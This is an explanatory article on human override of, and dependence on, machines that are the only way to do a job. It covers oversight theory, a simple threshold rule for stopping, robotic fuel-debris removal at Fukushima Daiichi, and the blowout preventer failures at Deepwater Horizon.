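# Human override and dependence when only robotic systems can do the job

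## Declining, stopping and depending on a machine: the basic ideas

Human override is a person's power to replace what an automatic machine is doing, or is about to do, with another action. Designers build it into most powered machinery, from the red button on a factory press to the switch that disconnects an autopilot. Usually a person can then take over, as when a pilot flies the aircraft or a colleague finishes the batch by hand. For some work, nobody can. Robots handle material too radioactive to approach and turn valves on the seabed deeper than divers can reach, and automatic systems respond to events that are over before a person has noticed them. In other trades, people did the work themselves until a machine (or a computer program, here counted as a machine) took it over, and they have since lost the skill. Someone in charge can still override the machine in all these cases, but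 how much is lost by doing so varies enormously.

### The terms

Take a water company that repairs its large mains with a robot, which crawls along the inside of the pipe and seals the joints.

To *decline* is to decide, before the machine starts, that it will not do the job, as when a duty manager reads the survey of an old pipe and leaves the robot in its van. To *stop* is to interrupt the machine at work. For example, an operator halts the robot halfway along the pipe because the camera shows the wall flaking. To *override* is to replace the machine's action with one a person has chosen, as when the operator takes the joystick and steers the robot to a different joint. Declining and stopping are the simplest overrides, since the person chooses to have the machine do nothing. Their consequences can differ a good deal, because declining leaves a leaking pipe unrepaired, while stopping halfway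 may leave the pipe open.

A *safe state* is a condition in which people can leave the machine alone and no harm follows, such as the robot parked with its tools folded in a drained pipe. A *fallback* is another way of performing the function, together with the people, tools and practice it needs. For example, a crew might dig up the street and replace the pipe from above. A manual alone is not a fallback, and a crew that last dug up a main fifteen years ago does not count either, because it is out of practice.

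The *cost of stopping* is everything lost when the machine halts, including the value of its work until something else does it. For the water company, that means the operator's idle hours and the much larger loss from each day a district goes without water. *Dependence* means that this cost is high because no working fallback exists. The water company depends on its robot because it has sold its excavators and the last of the digging crew has retired. Dependence isn't determined by how often a machine is used. A company that keeps a practised crew does not depend on the robot even if it sends it into every main, and a company may depend entirely on a machine it switches on once in ten years.

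### Two ways of having no alternative

People could never do some tasks, because the place is too hot, too radioactive or too deep for them, or because the work requires faster reactions than theirs. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, gives the example of a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, where a failure can develop within a few seconds and without warning. An operator who had watched the instruments all day would be no better placed to respond than one who had just walked in. Bainbridge concluded that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, however much it costs, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

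In other cases, people used to do the task but no longer can, because the skilled workers retired, the tools were scrapped and the training course closed. The work is still physically possible for people. The water company could buy excavators again and train a crew, but this might take a year or two, and a burst main needs repair sooner than that.

The remedy depends on whether people could ever do the task. If they never could, the fallback has to be another machine, preferably an *independent backup* built differently enough that one fault does not disable both. Without a backup machine, the only option is to plan for living without the function for a while. If people once could do the task but no longer can, someone let that ability lapse, often through a series of small, sensible savings, and someone can pay to restore it.

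A task that people could once do can become one that only machines can do. Clerks once settled payments between banks by hand, and clerks could learn to do so again, but no number of them could settle a modern day's volume. Once a machine does a job quickly, other people arrange their work around its pace, and the job grows beyond what people could do without it.

### Why a stop button is not enough

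An operator sitting next to a machine's stop button can stop the machine in practice only if they have the authority to press the button, know that something is wrong, and have time to act. The button must also work, and people must be able to bear the consequences of stopping the machine.

Researchers studying human oversight of AI systems have produced a similar list. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective only with causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on that account. They ask whether the overseer has the authority, skill, willingness and understanding of the situation to intervene. They also ask whether the intervention is available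 and viable at that moment, given its effort, cost, urgency and the chance that it will itself do harm.

A person may have the authority to override a machine on paper but not in practice. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), calls for more formal and robust oversight where automated decisions put people at high risk. DLA Piper, a law firm commenting on the supervisor's checklist, observes that a governance document may keep a person "in the loop" while the real workflow gives that person little time. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), another law firm's summary of the supervisor's earlier work, adds that operators should be able to act without fear of repercussions. Sterz and colleagues point out that paperwork can also discourage overrides, since a person who must file a report after each one may let a doubtful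 output stand.

Operators have difficulty getting the information they need. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Operators therefore have to rely on an alarm, and someone has to notice when the alarm fails. A deeper problem arises if the company installed the machine because it makes decisions faster and takes more into account than a person can. The operator then cannot check those decisions as they are made and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

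Operators need time to prepare as well as time to react. Bainbridge reports that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has just been summoned by an alarm starts without that preparation. Sterz and colleagues note that when the chance to intervene lasts only a split second, time pressure can remove causal power altogether, because nobody can press the button in time.

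Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to make a difference "pseudo-options". Examples are a broken stop button and a working one in an organisation where everyone else routinely disregards the operator's decision.

The two accounts differ on whether an unbearable result reduces an operator's power to stop a machine. Sterz and colleagues distinguish a pseudo-option from an option that is real but unattractive, such as halting an entire production line for fun. On that view, an operator who would cause a disaster by stopping the machine still has full causal power. Gaube and colleagues include the cost and risk of an intervention in its feasibility, so they would consider stopping the machine less feasible for this operator. The second view fits dependence better. Sterz and colleagues expect a well-intentioned overseer to weigh the interests of users and others along with the risk,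 so an overseer with a working button and a clear view of the danger may be right to leave a dangerous machine running. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. This illusion can arise even when every component works, if the result of stopping the machine would be unbearable.

### Safe when halted, or safe only while working

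Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015), an entry in the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines a fail-safe system as one "capable of preserving safety in the case of failure". According to a note to the entry, the safe conditions depend on the application. Stopping the blade makes a circular saw harmless, but stopping the engines puts an aircraft in flight in far more danger. Standards for safety-critical electronics also require designers to prove that the system will reach its safe state within a defined time after it detects a fault, according to IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems*.

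Bainbridge's advice follows the same division. The machine should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. Where shutdown is too complex or expensive, or the machine is an aircraft in flight, someone or something has to stabilise it instead. An operator can handle the shutdown if the process can keep running for several minutes while they work out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, operators may "buy time" with responses they can make without thinking, which requires frequent practice on a realistic simulator.

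For a machine that must keep working, "safe state" means almost the opposite of what it usually does. Texas Instruments (2020), in a paper on electronics for road vehicles, interprets it as "maintained functionality in the case of failure over a defined time". The company has an interest in the matter because it sells parts for such systems, but the logic is sound. If stopping is dangerous, the machine has to keep working until it reaches a place or a moment where it can stop safely. A person who distrusts such a machine therefore gains little from a plain stop button, because stopping it safely requires switching to something else that already works.

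For the many machines that fall between the saw and the aircraft, whether a halt is safe depends on how long it lasts. A hospital infusion pump that stops and sounds an alarm need not endanger the patient if a nurse arrives before the missed dose matters. With no nurse on the ward, the same stoppage could kill the patient. Whether a machine is "safe when halted" therefore depends on where it is, who is nearby and how long it stays halted.

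Even a safe halt can have serious consequences. The water company's robot can sit in a drained pipe for a month without injuring anyone, but the district has no water during that time. If the pipe supplies a hospital, the harm is as real as any the robot could have caused by moving.

### A rule for stopping

A simple calculation shows how having a fallback changes what an operator can reasonably do. The rule it uses is deliberately simplified, and the numbers are invented.

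Let *p* be the chance that the machine does harm if it continues, *H* the size of that harm, and *S* the cost of stopping, with *H* and *S* in the same units. Assume that stopping averts the harm completely. Letting the machine run then costs *p* × *H* on average, and stopping it costs *S* for certain. The operator should stop when

*p* × *H* > *S*, or equivalently when *p* > *S* / *H*.

Suppose a robot might cause 1,000 units of harm if it keeps running. If a fallback can take over quickly, stopping the robot causes 10 units of harm, and the operator should stop it as soon as the chance of the larger harm passes 1%. Without the fallback, stopping causes 300 units of harm and the threshold rises to 30%, so the operator has reason to press the same stop button far less often.

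| Chance of harm | Expected loss if the machine continues | Best choice with a fallback (*S* = 10) | Best choice without one (*S* = 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | Continue, expected loss 5 | Continue, expected loss 5 |
| 10% | 100 | Stop, loss 10 | Continue, expected loss 100 |
| 50% | 500 | Stop, loss 10 | Stop, loss 300 |

At a 10% chance of harm, an operator without a fallback is right to carry on, but the expected loss is ten times what it would be with a fallback. The top row helps explain how organisations end up without one. When the machine is running well, as it is on most days, the fallback makes no difference. A manager who reviews the budget on such a day sees a crew that costs money and saves none. The crew is useful only on bad days, when there is no time to rebuild it if it has been cut.

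These thresholds assume, optimistically, that stopping averts all the harm. If it averts only half, both thresholds double, to 2% and 60%. If it averts a quarter, the operator with a fallback should stop at 4%, but the threshold for the operator without one rises to 120%, so no probability of disaster would justify stopping. Delay raises the thresholds because a late stop averts less harm. A higher threshold also encourages delay. A vague suspicion may be enough to justify stopping when the threshold is 1%, but an operator who needs to believe in a 30% chance of disaster will want better evidence, which takes time to collect.

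The rule also adds up losses that may fall on different people, such as the company that pays for a halt and the neighbours who may be harmed without one. An operator who fears losing their job adds a loss to *S* that nobody else would count. Anyone who thinks some harms are too serious to risk will refuse to average them in this way and will want to stop sooner. All of these objections leave *S* high, so people still lack the power that a fallback would give them.

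### Wiener, Collingridge and Bainbridge

In a lecture to a scientific audience in December 1959, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician whose book *Cybernetics* gave the study of control and communication its name, warned that people may be too slow to intervene in what a machine does. In the published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. He argued that people may in principle be able to understand everything a machine does, yet may not do so until long after it has finished, just as a driver who sees a wall and brakes may still hit it.

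Wiener distinguished the power to act from the knowledge of when to act. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because the body sends no report of its own position. This knowledge can be missing even when there is plenty of time to act. In another of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have halted the line at any time in those six months but didn't know there was a reason to. Wiener's remedy applies before the machine starts, when people can still decline to use it. If they won't be able to interrupt it in time, they should first be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

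That requires a good deal of foresight, and David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, doubted that people would have it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he described a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people could easily change it but do not yet know what is wrong with it. By the time they know, "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming", as quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018).

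In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that many who cite the argument neglect all but its best-known and gloomiest part. Collingridge defined a "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, which is the closest published concept to *S*. Control cost concerns the correction of a whole technology over years, while *S* concerns one machine on one day, but the first adds to the second because a society that has built everything around one way of doing something loses a lot each time it is interrupted. Collingridge also explained how this dependence develops without anyone intending it. In his example, energy planners expand supply because they expect demand to grow, consumers adjust to the larger supply, and the growth in demand then seems to prove the planners right.

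He advised keeping other options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes people can find and correct quickly and cheaply. Many small units meet these aims better than a few huge ones that rely on specialised infrastructure. But they give up economies of scale, which a competitor may refuse to do. Genus and Stirling also point out that he wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but did not explain how to identify them or give them influence against powerful interests.

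Collingridge wrote about plant and policy. Bainbridge, three years later, looked at the person in the control room, and found that a fallback made of people can decay while the staff list stays the same. An experienced operator changes the output of a process with a few smooth actions; an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills fade without use, the fine judgement of strength and timing above all, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic process may take over as a novice. This happens at the worst moment. If someone has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, and the job then calls for more skill than usual. (The accounting firm that later switched its software off supplies evidence of such *skill erosion* in office work.)

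Bainbridge also saw that the first years of automation are misleading, because the people who watch over a new system used to do its work by hand. The system is "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators will not have. A company that tests its fallback in those years may get a good result and wrongly expect it to last. She proposed letting operators run the process by hand for a short part of every shift or, where managers reject that idea, providing simulators. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general problem-solving as well as set responses. She added that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

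## Fukushima Daiichi: removing melted fuel where no person can enter

Fukushima Daiichi is a nuclear power station on the north-east coast of Japan. After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, its cooling failed and the cores of three of its six reactors melted. The molten fuel ran down, mixed with steel and concrete, and hardened. AFP (2026) reports that there are around 880 tons of this material, known as fuel debris. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which runs the station, intends to remove the debris, which only machines can reach.

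Radiation keeps people out. TEPCO's *Results of RPV internal investigation* (2026) gives readings from Unit 2 as high as 15 to 70 gray per hour. A gray measures the radiation energy a body absorbs, and a sudden dose of about 5 gray to the whole body kills most people who get no treatment. A worker would absorb that much in 20 minutes at the lower reading and in just over four minutes at the higher one. Protective suits keep radioactive dust off the skin but do not stop gamma rays, so if a robot fails, only another robot can be sent in.

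### How an operation runs

The debris lies in and below the reactor's pressure vessel, inside a larger shell called the primary containment vessel. At Unit 2, TEPCO enters the containment through an opening, X-6. Before the accident, workers used it to remove the machinery that moved the control rods, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). To reopen it, crews put up sealed chambers outside, opened the hatch, and cleared the deposits and cables behind it with water jets and a pushing rod.

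TEPCO developed its current robot with the International Research Institute for Nuclear Decommissioning (IRID), a Japanese research association. IRID and TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation* (2026) describes an arm about 22 metres long that weighs 4.6 tonnes and sits folded in a steel enclosure outside the opening. A shielded pipe and an isolation valve connect the enclosure to the containment. Operators in a remote control room keep the valve closed while they test the arm and a two-armed manipulator, which changes the arm's tools and cameras inside the enclosure. They then open the valve and extend the arm through X-6, with a gap of only 10 to 20 millimetres around it.

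The operators move the arm by running programs that engineers have checked on full-size mock-ups, rather than steering it freely. They follow its position through its cameras and a virtual model of the surroundings. They can halt a program, but if they improvised a different movement, they could no longer be sure the path was clear. They control the manipulator manually, however. After the arm has picked up a sample with a metal brush or a vacuum container, the manipulator packs it for removal, and staff measure its radiation before it leaves the building.

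Most chances to stop the work come before the robot goes inside or while it can still come back. In a drone survey of Unit 3 on 5 March 2026, flying took up a small part of the operation. According to TEPCO's log (2026), operators switched on the equipment at 9:31, opened the isolation valve at 11:06 and closed it at 12:24. While the valve was open, two drones flew for about eight minutes each.

The important decision with the arm is whether to open the valve, and in July 2026 TEPCO had reason to wait. During checks in the enclosure, the brake on one of the arm's joints would not release, although the joint's drive had passed its tests after maintenance, both alone and in the assembled arm. Engineers found no electrical fault, tried shaking the joint without success, and concluded that its motor needed replacing. TEPCO put the schedule under review. The fault had no worse consequences because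 the arm was still in its enclosure.

### The trial removals

TEPCO first planned to use this arm for all the trial removals. IRID and TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation and Status of Preparations* (2020) set out a plan to collect powdery debris several times, about a gram each time. Work on building the arm began in Britain in 2018, and it reached Japan in July 2021, but testing and repairs took a long time. For the first two trials, TEPCO instead used a simpler telescopic device that worked rather like a fishing rod and could reach only a small area.

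TEPCO had to interrupt the first trial and announced on 28 October 2024 that it had restarted, according to ANS's *TEPCO restarts trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris* (2024). The cameras on the telescopic device, which gave operators their only view of the work, had malfunctioned. In November the device brought out less than a gram. A second trial began in the spring of 2025, aimed at a spot closer to the core, according to The Independent. The two trials together retrieved about 0.9 grams, roughly a billionth of the total. That is enough for a laboratory to analyse, but analysing it can show little about how the rest of the debris varies within the three reactors.

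The camera trouble also delayed the big arm. Engineers exposed its cameras to radiation and found that some failed sooner than the manufacturer had specified, and they could not buy spares. They switched to a type TEPCO had used before. Japan's economy ministry reported that the extra tests would push the start into the 2026 fiscal year, which runs from April to March (METI, 2025).

TEPCO began inserting the arm on 2 October 2026, after four postponements, according to Yomiuri Shimbun's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026). Operators plan to spend three or four months clearing obstacles and surveying the interior. They will cut away old rails with a jet of water and abrasive, and collect measurements for the design of later machines. They then hope to remove a few grams of debris before the fiscal year ends in March 2027. Jiji Press reports that the whole campaign should take about half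 a year.

### When a robot stops inside

Operators can halt a robot inside the containment by ceasing to send commands, but retrieving it may be impossible because nobody can go in to free it. On 16 February 2017, TEPCO sent a robot into Unit 2 to inspect the grating beneath the pressure vessel. The robot entered at about 7:50 a.m., ran into an obstruction and never reached its objective. The company gave up shortly after 3 p.m. and eventually cut the control cable, The Japan Times (2017) reported.

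A lost robot can obstruct later ones, even though losing it causes no explosion or injury and so counts as a safe failure by the usual test. The danger is greater with the new arm, which nearly fills the opening it passes through. If it jammed in X-6, it would hold the isolation valve open and block the route for everything else, though the sealed enclosure would still keep the containment shut off from the building. To be in a safe state, the arm therefore has to be back in the enclosure with the valve closed rather than just stopped.

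The joint brakes can make the arm harder to retrieve. When the power is on, an electromagnet cancels the pull of a permanent magnet and a spring releases the brake. When the power fails, the permanent magnet clamps the joint where it is. This keeps a heavy arm from sagging onto whatever lies below, which is what an engineer would normally want from a fail-safe brake. But if the arm is bent when the power fails, it stays bent and will not fit back through a gap of a centimetre or two. The joint that failed to release in July 2026 would have caused far more trouble on the other side of the wall.

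IRID and TEPCO planned how to withdraw the arm and what to do after each kind of failure. Operators watch the current in the joint motors for early signs of trouble, so they can pull the arm back before it fails. If it has to stay inside for a time, they straighten it first.

| Failure | Planned response | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Joint motor in the arm | Withdraw the arm and test it | Delay |
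| Motor in the arm's tip | Cut off the tip and recover the rest | The investigation ends |
| Camera pictures too poor for precise work | Withdraw the arm and replace the cameras | Delay |
| Manipulator motor | Consider replacing the manipulator | A long delay |
| Arm and manipulator together | Consider cutting the arm away and recovering the rest | A long delay |

The last two rows contain only a commitment to "deliberate" a remedy that might be needed, not a tested procedure. Other parts of the plan have better support. IRID and TEPCO's *２号機 PCV内部調査・試験的取り出し作業の状況* (2025) records that engineers completed a test in which they pulled the arm out by force, and that operators were practising emergency recovery on a mock-up. Tests also confirmed that the control program and the virtual model could guide the arm back to its enclosure with all its cameras dead. Automation makes stopping easier here,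 because a person steering by eye could not bring the arm back without cameras. But the virtual model must still match what is in the containment, and it may not if something has shifted or fallen.

IRID and TEPCO exposed the replacement type of camera to about 60,000 gray and confirmed the manufacturer's rating, but that rating is below the dose they expect during the job. They accepted the shortfall because the manipulator can swap the cameras in the enclosure, so operators can replace the part most likely to wear out without sending anyone near it.

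All of this favours stopping early. Suppose, using invented numbers, that withdrawing the arm for a check delays the work by a week and a jammed arm delays it by a year. If the check reliably prevents the jam, operators should withdraw as soon as they think the chance of one is above 1 in 52, or about 2%. An odd current reading might be enough. Once the joint has locked, operators can no longer withdraw the arm for a check and have to decide where to cut it.

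### Why the debris can wait

TEPCO can also decline to send a robot in. The nuclear chain reaction ended in 2011, the debris gives off much less heat than it did then, and water keeps it cool whether or not a robot is at work, so the company does not have to remove any particular amount this year. At Deepwater Horizon, the oil-well blowout covered in the next section, every day of waiting did damage. TEPCO has used its freedom to wait by postponing full removal, which it once hoped to begin in the early 2030s. In July 2025 it moved the start to 2037 at the earliest.

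Some of the delay has been useful, because a removal machine ordered five years earlier would have been designed without knowledge of a large hole in Unit 3's pressure vessel. Full-scale removal is to begin at that unit, where the only usable way in is an opening about 14 centimetres across, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit 3 PCV Internal Investigation* (2026). Small drones went through it in March 2026. From their pictures, TEPCO worked out that the bottom of the pressure vessel has an oval hole up to three metres wide, according to Xinhua's *日本福岛核事故反应堆压力容器底部存在约3米大洞* (2026). The company now expects to use that hole to remove debris, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports in *В корпусе третьего реактора «Фукусимы-1» обнаружили трехметровую прожженную дыру* (2026), citing the Asahi Shimbun.

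Better robots may also arrive in the meantime. The Japanese government and TEPCO plan to bring companies and universities together to study AI-controlled robots, according to *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* (김, 2026), a Korean summary of a Nikkei report. The consortium is so far only a plan, and hardly a reason by itself to delay anything.

Each year that the melted fuel stays in place, more contaminated water forms as rain and groundwater enter the damaged buildings and mix with the cooling water. The amount can be reduced, however. TEPCO's *福島第一原子力発電所の廃止措置等の進捗状況* (2026) puts the flow at about 60 cubic metres a day in fiscal 2025, down from 470 in fiscal 2014. The company achieved this with an underground wall of frozen soil, paving, roof repairs and seals between buildings, while removing almost no debris. Low rainfall slightly lowered the latest figure, and TEPCO estimates 70 cubic metres a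 day for an average year. Even at 60, the station produces nearly 22,000 cubic metres a year that must be treated and then stored or discharged.

Earthquakes are harder to deal with. The buildings have already been through one disaster and are aging, and radiation makes it difficult to inspect or strengthen the parts nearest the debris. Another strong shock could damage the structures around the debris or the equipment that cools it. Mail.ru's *Из второго блока «Фукусимы» начали извлекать ядерное топливо*, summarizing an Asahi report, notes that an earthquake could also lower the water covering the used fuel in the upper-floor pools.

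Here too, TEPCO can make waiting less risky while the debris stays in place, by emptying the fuel pools. In June 2026 it began removing fuel from the Unit 2 pool with remotely operated cranes, after workers practised on dummies of nearly the same shape and weight as the real fuel. By mid-November they had removed 126 of 615 fuel assemblies, according to Jiji Press' *２号機燃料取り出し「順調」＝廃炉の作業員ら*. They paused on 19 October to inspect the equipment and make room in the pool that receives the fuel, and expected to resume in the spring. A pause of several months is tolerable there, though the remaining fuel stays in the more vulnerable pool during that time. Unit 1 is further behind. Its pool still holds 392 assemblies, and wreckage from the 2011 explosion covers the floor above, according to Suzuki (2026), *Fukushima nuke plant struggles to clear radioactive waste debris*, in the Asahi Shimbun.

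The machines age as well. Engineers testing the big arm found that parts had deteriorated before it entered the reactor. The cameras are unobtainable, and other components of a one-off robot may become so too. If TEPCO waits for a better design, it must also keep the suppliers and operators who know the present one, or it may be left without a working version of either.

The government and TEPCO aim to finish decommissioning by 2051 (*Fukushima N-Plant Debris Retrieval Robot to Be Deployed*, The Japan News, 2026). If removal starts in 2037 and has to finish by then, the machines must bring out about 63 tonnes a year, or about 170 kilograms a day. Two trials recovered less than a gram in total, so it is hard to see that date as more than an aspiration.

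### Leaving the fuel under a permanent cover

If removal is so slow, TEPCO could abandon it and seal the debris in place. Soviet engineers did something similar at Chernobyl in 1986, when they enclosed the wrecked reactor in steel and concrete.

There is a reasonable case for this. Removal exposes workers to radiation even when robots do the most dangerous work, because people still have to install and maintain the equipment. Cutting debris raises radioactive dust. The removed material would still be dangerous waste that has to be stored, and Japan has no final disposal site for it. Suzuki describes TEPCO as already racing to build enough storage for the waste from clearing Unit 1. The radiation also falls over time. Caesium-137, a major source of it, decays by half every 30 years, so only about a tenth is left after a century.

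But other constituents last much longer. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and no building will stand for that long. The Chernobyl shelter needed a second, much larger one over it after 30 years. A roof at Fukushima would keep out rain but not groundwater, so the pumps and barriers would have to keep working beneath it, in a country with frequent earthquakes. The interests of nearby residents matter too, because a permanent cover would leave them living beside the fuel indefinitely. TEPCO's *これからの廃炉の取り組み2026* (2026) presents decommissioning as work to reduce the risk to them and to the environment, and commits the company to pursuing it alongside the region's recovery.

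Much depends on whether engineers could keep the debris dry and stable for longer than any one cover lasts, and the samples taken so far are too small to show whether they could. In the meantime, a cover that leaves a way in is a much safer choice than filling the reactors with concrete. It would limit weather damage, allow the caesium to decay, and let a later generation use better robots or decide against removal. Concrete would take that choice away, since anyone who later found the seal leaking would have to cut through it to reach the fuel. The case for delay is therefore stronger than the case for entombment, provided that TEPCO keeps paying for the pumps, repairs and surveys that make delay tolerable.

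## Deepwater Horizon: closing a well that only robots could reach

Deepwater Horizon was a floating drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Transocean owned it, and the oil company BP hired it to drill the Macondo well in about 1,500 metres of water. On 20 April 2010 oil and gas surged up the well and exploded on the rig, killing 11 people. The rig sank two days later, and oil flowed into the sea until 15 July. Unlike TEPCO at Fukushima, BP could not wait, and its engineers could work on the well only with underwater vehicles that pilots steered from ships.

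### The blowout preventer

A blowout preventer is a stack of valves on top of a well, with the drill pipe running down through the middle. The one at Macondo stood about 16 metres tall. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) describes its parts. Two annular preventers, which are thick rubber rings, squeeze inward around the pipe. Below them, pipe rams close on it from both sides. These devices block the space around the pipe but leave the pipe itself open. Only the blind shear ram can cut the pipe with its blades and then seal the whole well. The casing shear ram is stronger and cuts thicker steel, but it does not seal the well.

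The crew normally operated the rams by pressing buttons on the rig, which sent a signal down a cable to two control pods on the stack, one blue and one yellow. Either pod could open the valves that drove the rams. There were four other ways to close the blind shear ram in an emergency.

| Trigger | What starts it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency disconnect | A button on the rig, which also releases the rig from the well | A crew member |
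| Deadman | Loss of power and signals from the rig, of contact between the pods, and of hydraulic pressure | Nobody, once the crew have armed it |
| Autoshear | The upper part of the stack comes loose | Nobody |
| Underwater vehicle | Hydraulic fluid pumped into a panel on the stack | A pilot on a ship |

All four triggers work the same pair of blades, which limits how much the duplication can help. If each pod failed one time in ten, independently of the other, both would fail together one time in a hundred. If the ram also failed one time in ten, the system would fail about 11% of the time. A third pod would reduce that only to about 10%.

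The blind shear ram could not reliably cut the 6⅝-inch pipe that the crew used for most of the drilling at Macondo. Transocean's workaround was to cut the pipe with the casing shear ram first and then close the blind shear ram on the empty hole. The crew could do this by hand or set the emergency disconnect to do it, but the deadman and the autoshear could not do it. On 20 April the pipe in the preventer was narrower and within the blind shear ram's rating. Even so, the CSB concluded that if an annular preventer, the crew's first line of defence, had sealed, the extra pressure trapped would probably have prevented the blind shear ram, their last line of defence, from cutting the pipe.

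### The night of 20 April

The crew were preparing to leave the well for a later production team. BP and Transocean staff had misread a pressure test and believed cement had sealed the bottom of the well. As the crew replaced heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater, oil and gas began to enter the well at about 8:51 p.m., according to the CSB's computer simulation. By 9:09 the flow was strong enough to show clearly on the instruments. The driller looked into an odd pressure reading at 9:31, and at about 9:43 the crew closed the upper annular preventer.

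For those 52 minutes they had working controls and the authority to use them, but did not know they needed to. Wiener's factory owner was in the same position for six months. The delay mattered because a preventer works best before a blowout develops. The annular preventer did not seal, probably because the flow wore away its rubber.

At about 9:47 the crew closed one or two pipe rams, and these held. But gas that had already passed the preventer kept rising, and the first explosions came two minutes later. Between 9:52 and 9:56 a crew member pressed the emergency disconnect. The rig did not come free, and nothing indicated that the command had reached the seabed. The explosions had probably cut the power, signal and hydraulic lines, which should trigger the deadman.

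### Two faulty pods and a bent pipe

Both pods had wiring faults. The CSB believes that bad wiring in the blue pod made its electronics respond as if the rig's power and signals had failed, draining the pod's main battery before the day of the accident. In the yellow pod, someone had crossed the wires of the valve that sends high-pressure fluid to the blind shear ram. Either of the valve's two coils can open it, but the crossed wires made their magnetic fields cancel out, so the valve stayed shut.

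The yellow pod probably worked anyway, because a small battery serving one of the coils was also flat, which left the other coil unopposed and able to open the valve. The CSB supports this explanation with tests on a similar valve that it deliberately miswired. The valve stayed closed when both coils had power and opened when the testers cut power to one.

The pods were copies of each other, so neither was an independent backup in the sense used earlier. Neither could have passed the manufacturer's acceptance tests in the condition investigators found it. Transocean had probably rebuilt the yellow pod's valve on the rig. The company had published a test that would have exposed the crossed wires, but the CSB found no record that anyone ran it.

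Investigators disagree about what triggered the blind shear ram. The government hired the Norwegian firm Det Norske Veritas (DNV) to examine the recovered preventer. DNV concluded that an underwater vehicle triggered the ram at about 7:30 a.m. on 22 April, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf oil spill* (2011). The CSB thinks it more likely that the deadman triggered it within minutes of the explosion. In both accounts, the pipe had bent to one side, so part of it lay outside the blades and jammed them. gCaptain (2011) reported that the blades stopped 1.4 inches (about 3.5 centimetres) short of closing.

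The date matters because, if the CSB is right, an automatic backup reopened a well that the crew had just shut. The pipe rams were holding back the flow around the pipe when the blades punctured the pipe and let the oil out. The seal might not have lasted anyway, since the pipe led up to a burning rig that was about to sink. If DNV is right, the deadman failed, and the blades didn't move for a day and a half.

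DNV and the CSB also disagree about why the pipe bent. According to Bud's Offshore Energy (2011), DNV's account is that the flow pushed the pipe upward until a thick joint caught under the closed annular preventer, and the pipe below it buckled. The CSB calculates that the flow alone was too weak to bend the pipe. It attributes the bending to the closing of the pipe rams, which left much higher pressure inside the pipe than outside. Any pipe has a slight curve, and the wall on the outside of the curve has more area for the pressure to push on, so the curve grows. A columnist for Hart Energy, who was not an engineer, objected that the CSB called its own explanation a model and everyone else's a theory.

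The CSB has the stronger case on the pods because it had results from a second round of tests. These showed that the switches on DNV's first-round test equipment were misleading: they powered both coils when the operator selected one, and one when the operator selected both. The CSB's account of the bending is less certain, because BP and Cameron, the preventer's manufacturer, did not supply data it wanted to check a rival explanation, and it accepts that it cannot rule out some alternatives. If the CSB is right, though, the crew's correct response contributed to the blind shear ram's failure.

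### What the underwater vehicles tried

The vehicles did not start work on the preventer until about 6 p.m. on 21 April, some 20 hours after the explosion, partly because the fire made it dangerous to bring ships close. *Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper from a presidential inquiry, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, cites a Transocean superintendent's testimony that BP also held back because closing the well might force oil sideways into the rock and cause an underground blowout.

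On 22 April the pilots tried to activate the blind shear ram by pumping fluid into the panel, simulating the loss of connections that triggers the deadman, and cutting the pin that holds back the autoshear. On 23 April the Coast Guard admiral in charge said the preventer seemed to have done its job, though she gave no guarantee. BP and its contractors decided to leave the preventer alone to avoid disturbing the well. That afternoon the pilots found oil coming from the broken end of the riser, the long pipe that had linked the well to the rig.

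BP resumed on 25 April and gave up on 5 May. For nearly ten days, its engineers tried to close one of the rams through a panel that Transocean had reconnected to a different ram without properly recording the change. That other ram was for pressure tests and could not hold back oil from below. Harry Thierens, who led the work for BP, wrote in his notes: "I lost all faith in this BOP stack plumbing." The vehicles may also have pumped too weakly to move the rams, and sand in the oil was wearing the parts away.

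More than half a million barrels of oil leaked during the ten days spent on the wrong ram. But if the blades had already jammed on the bent pipe, a faster start and a correct diagram would probably have prevented little of the spill, because the underwater vehicles only gave people another way to send the command to the same damaged ram.

### From the failed preventer to the cap

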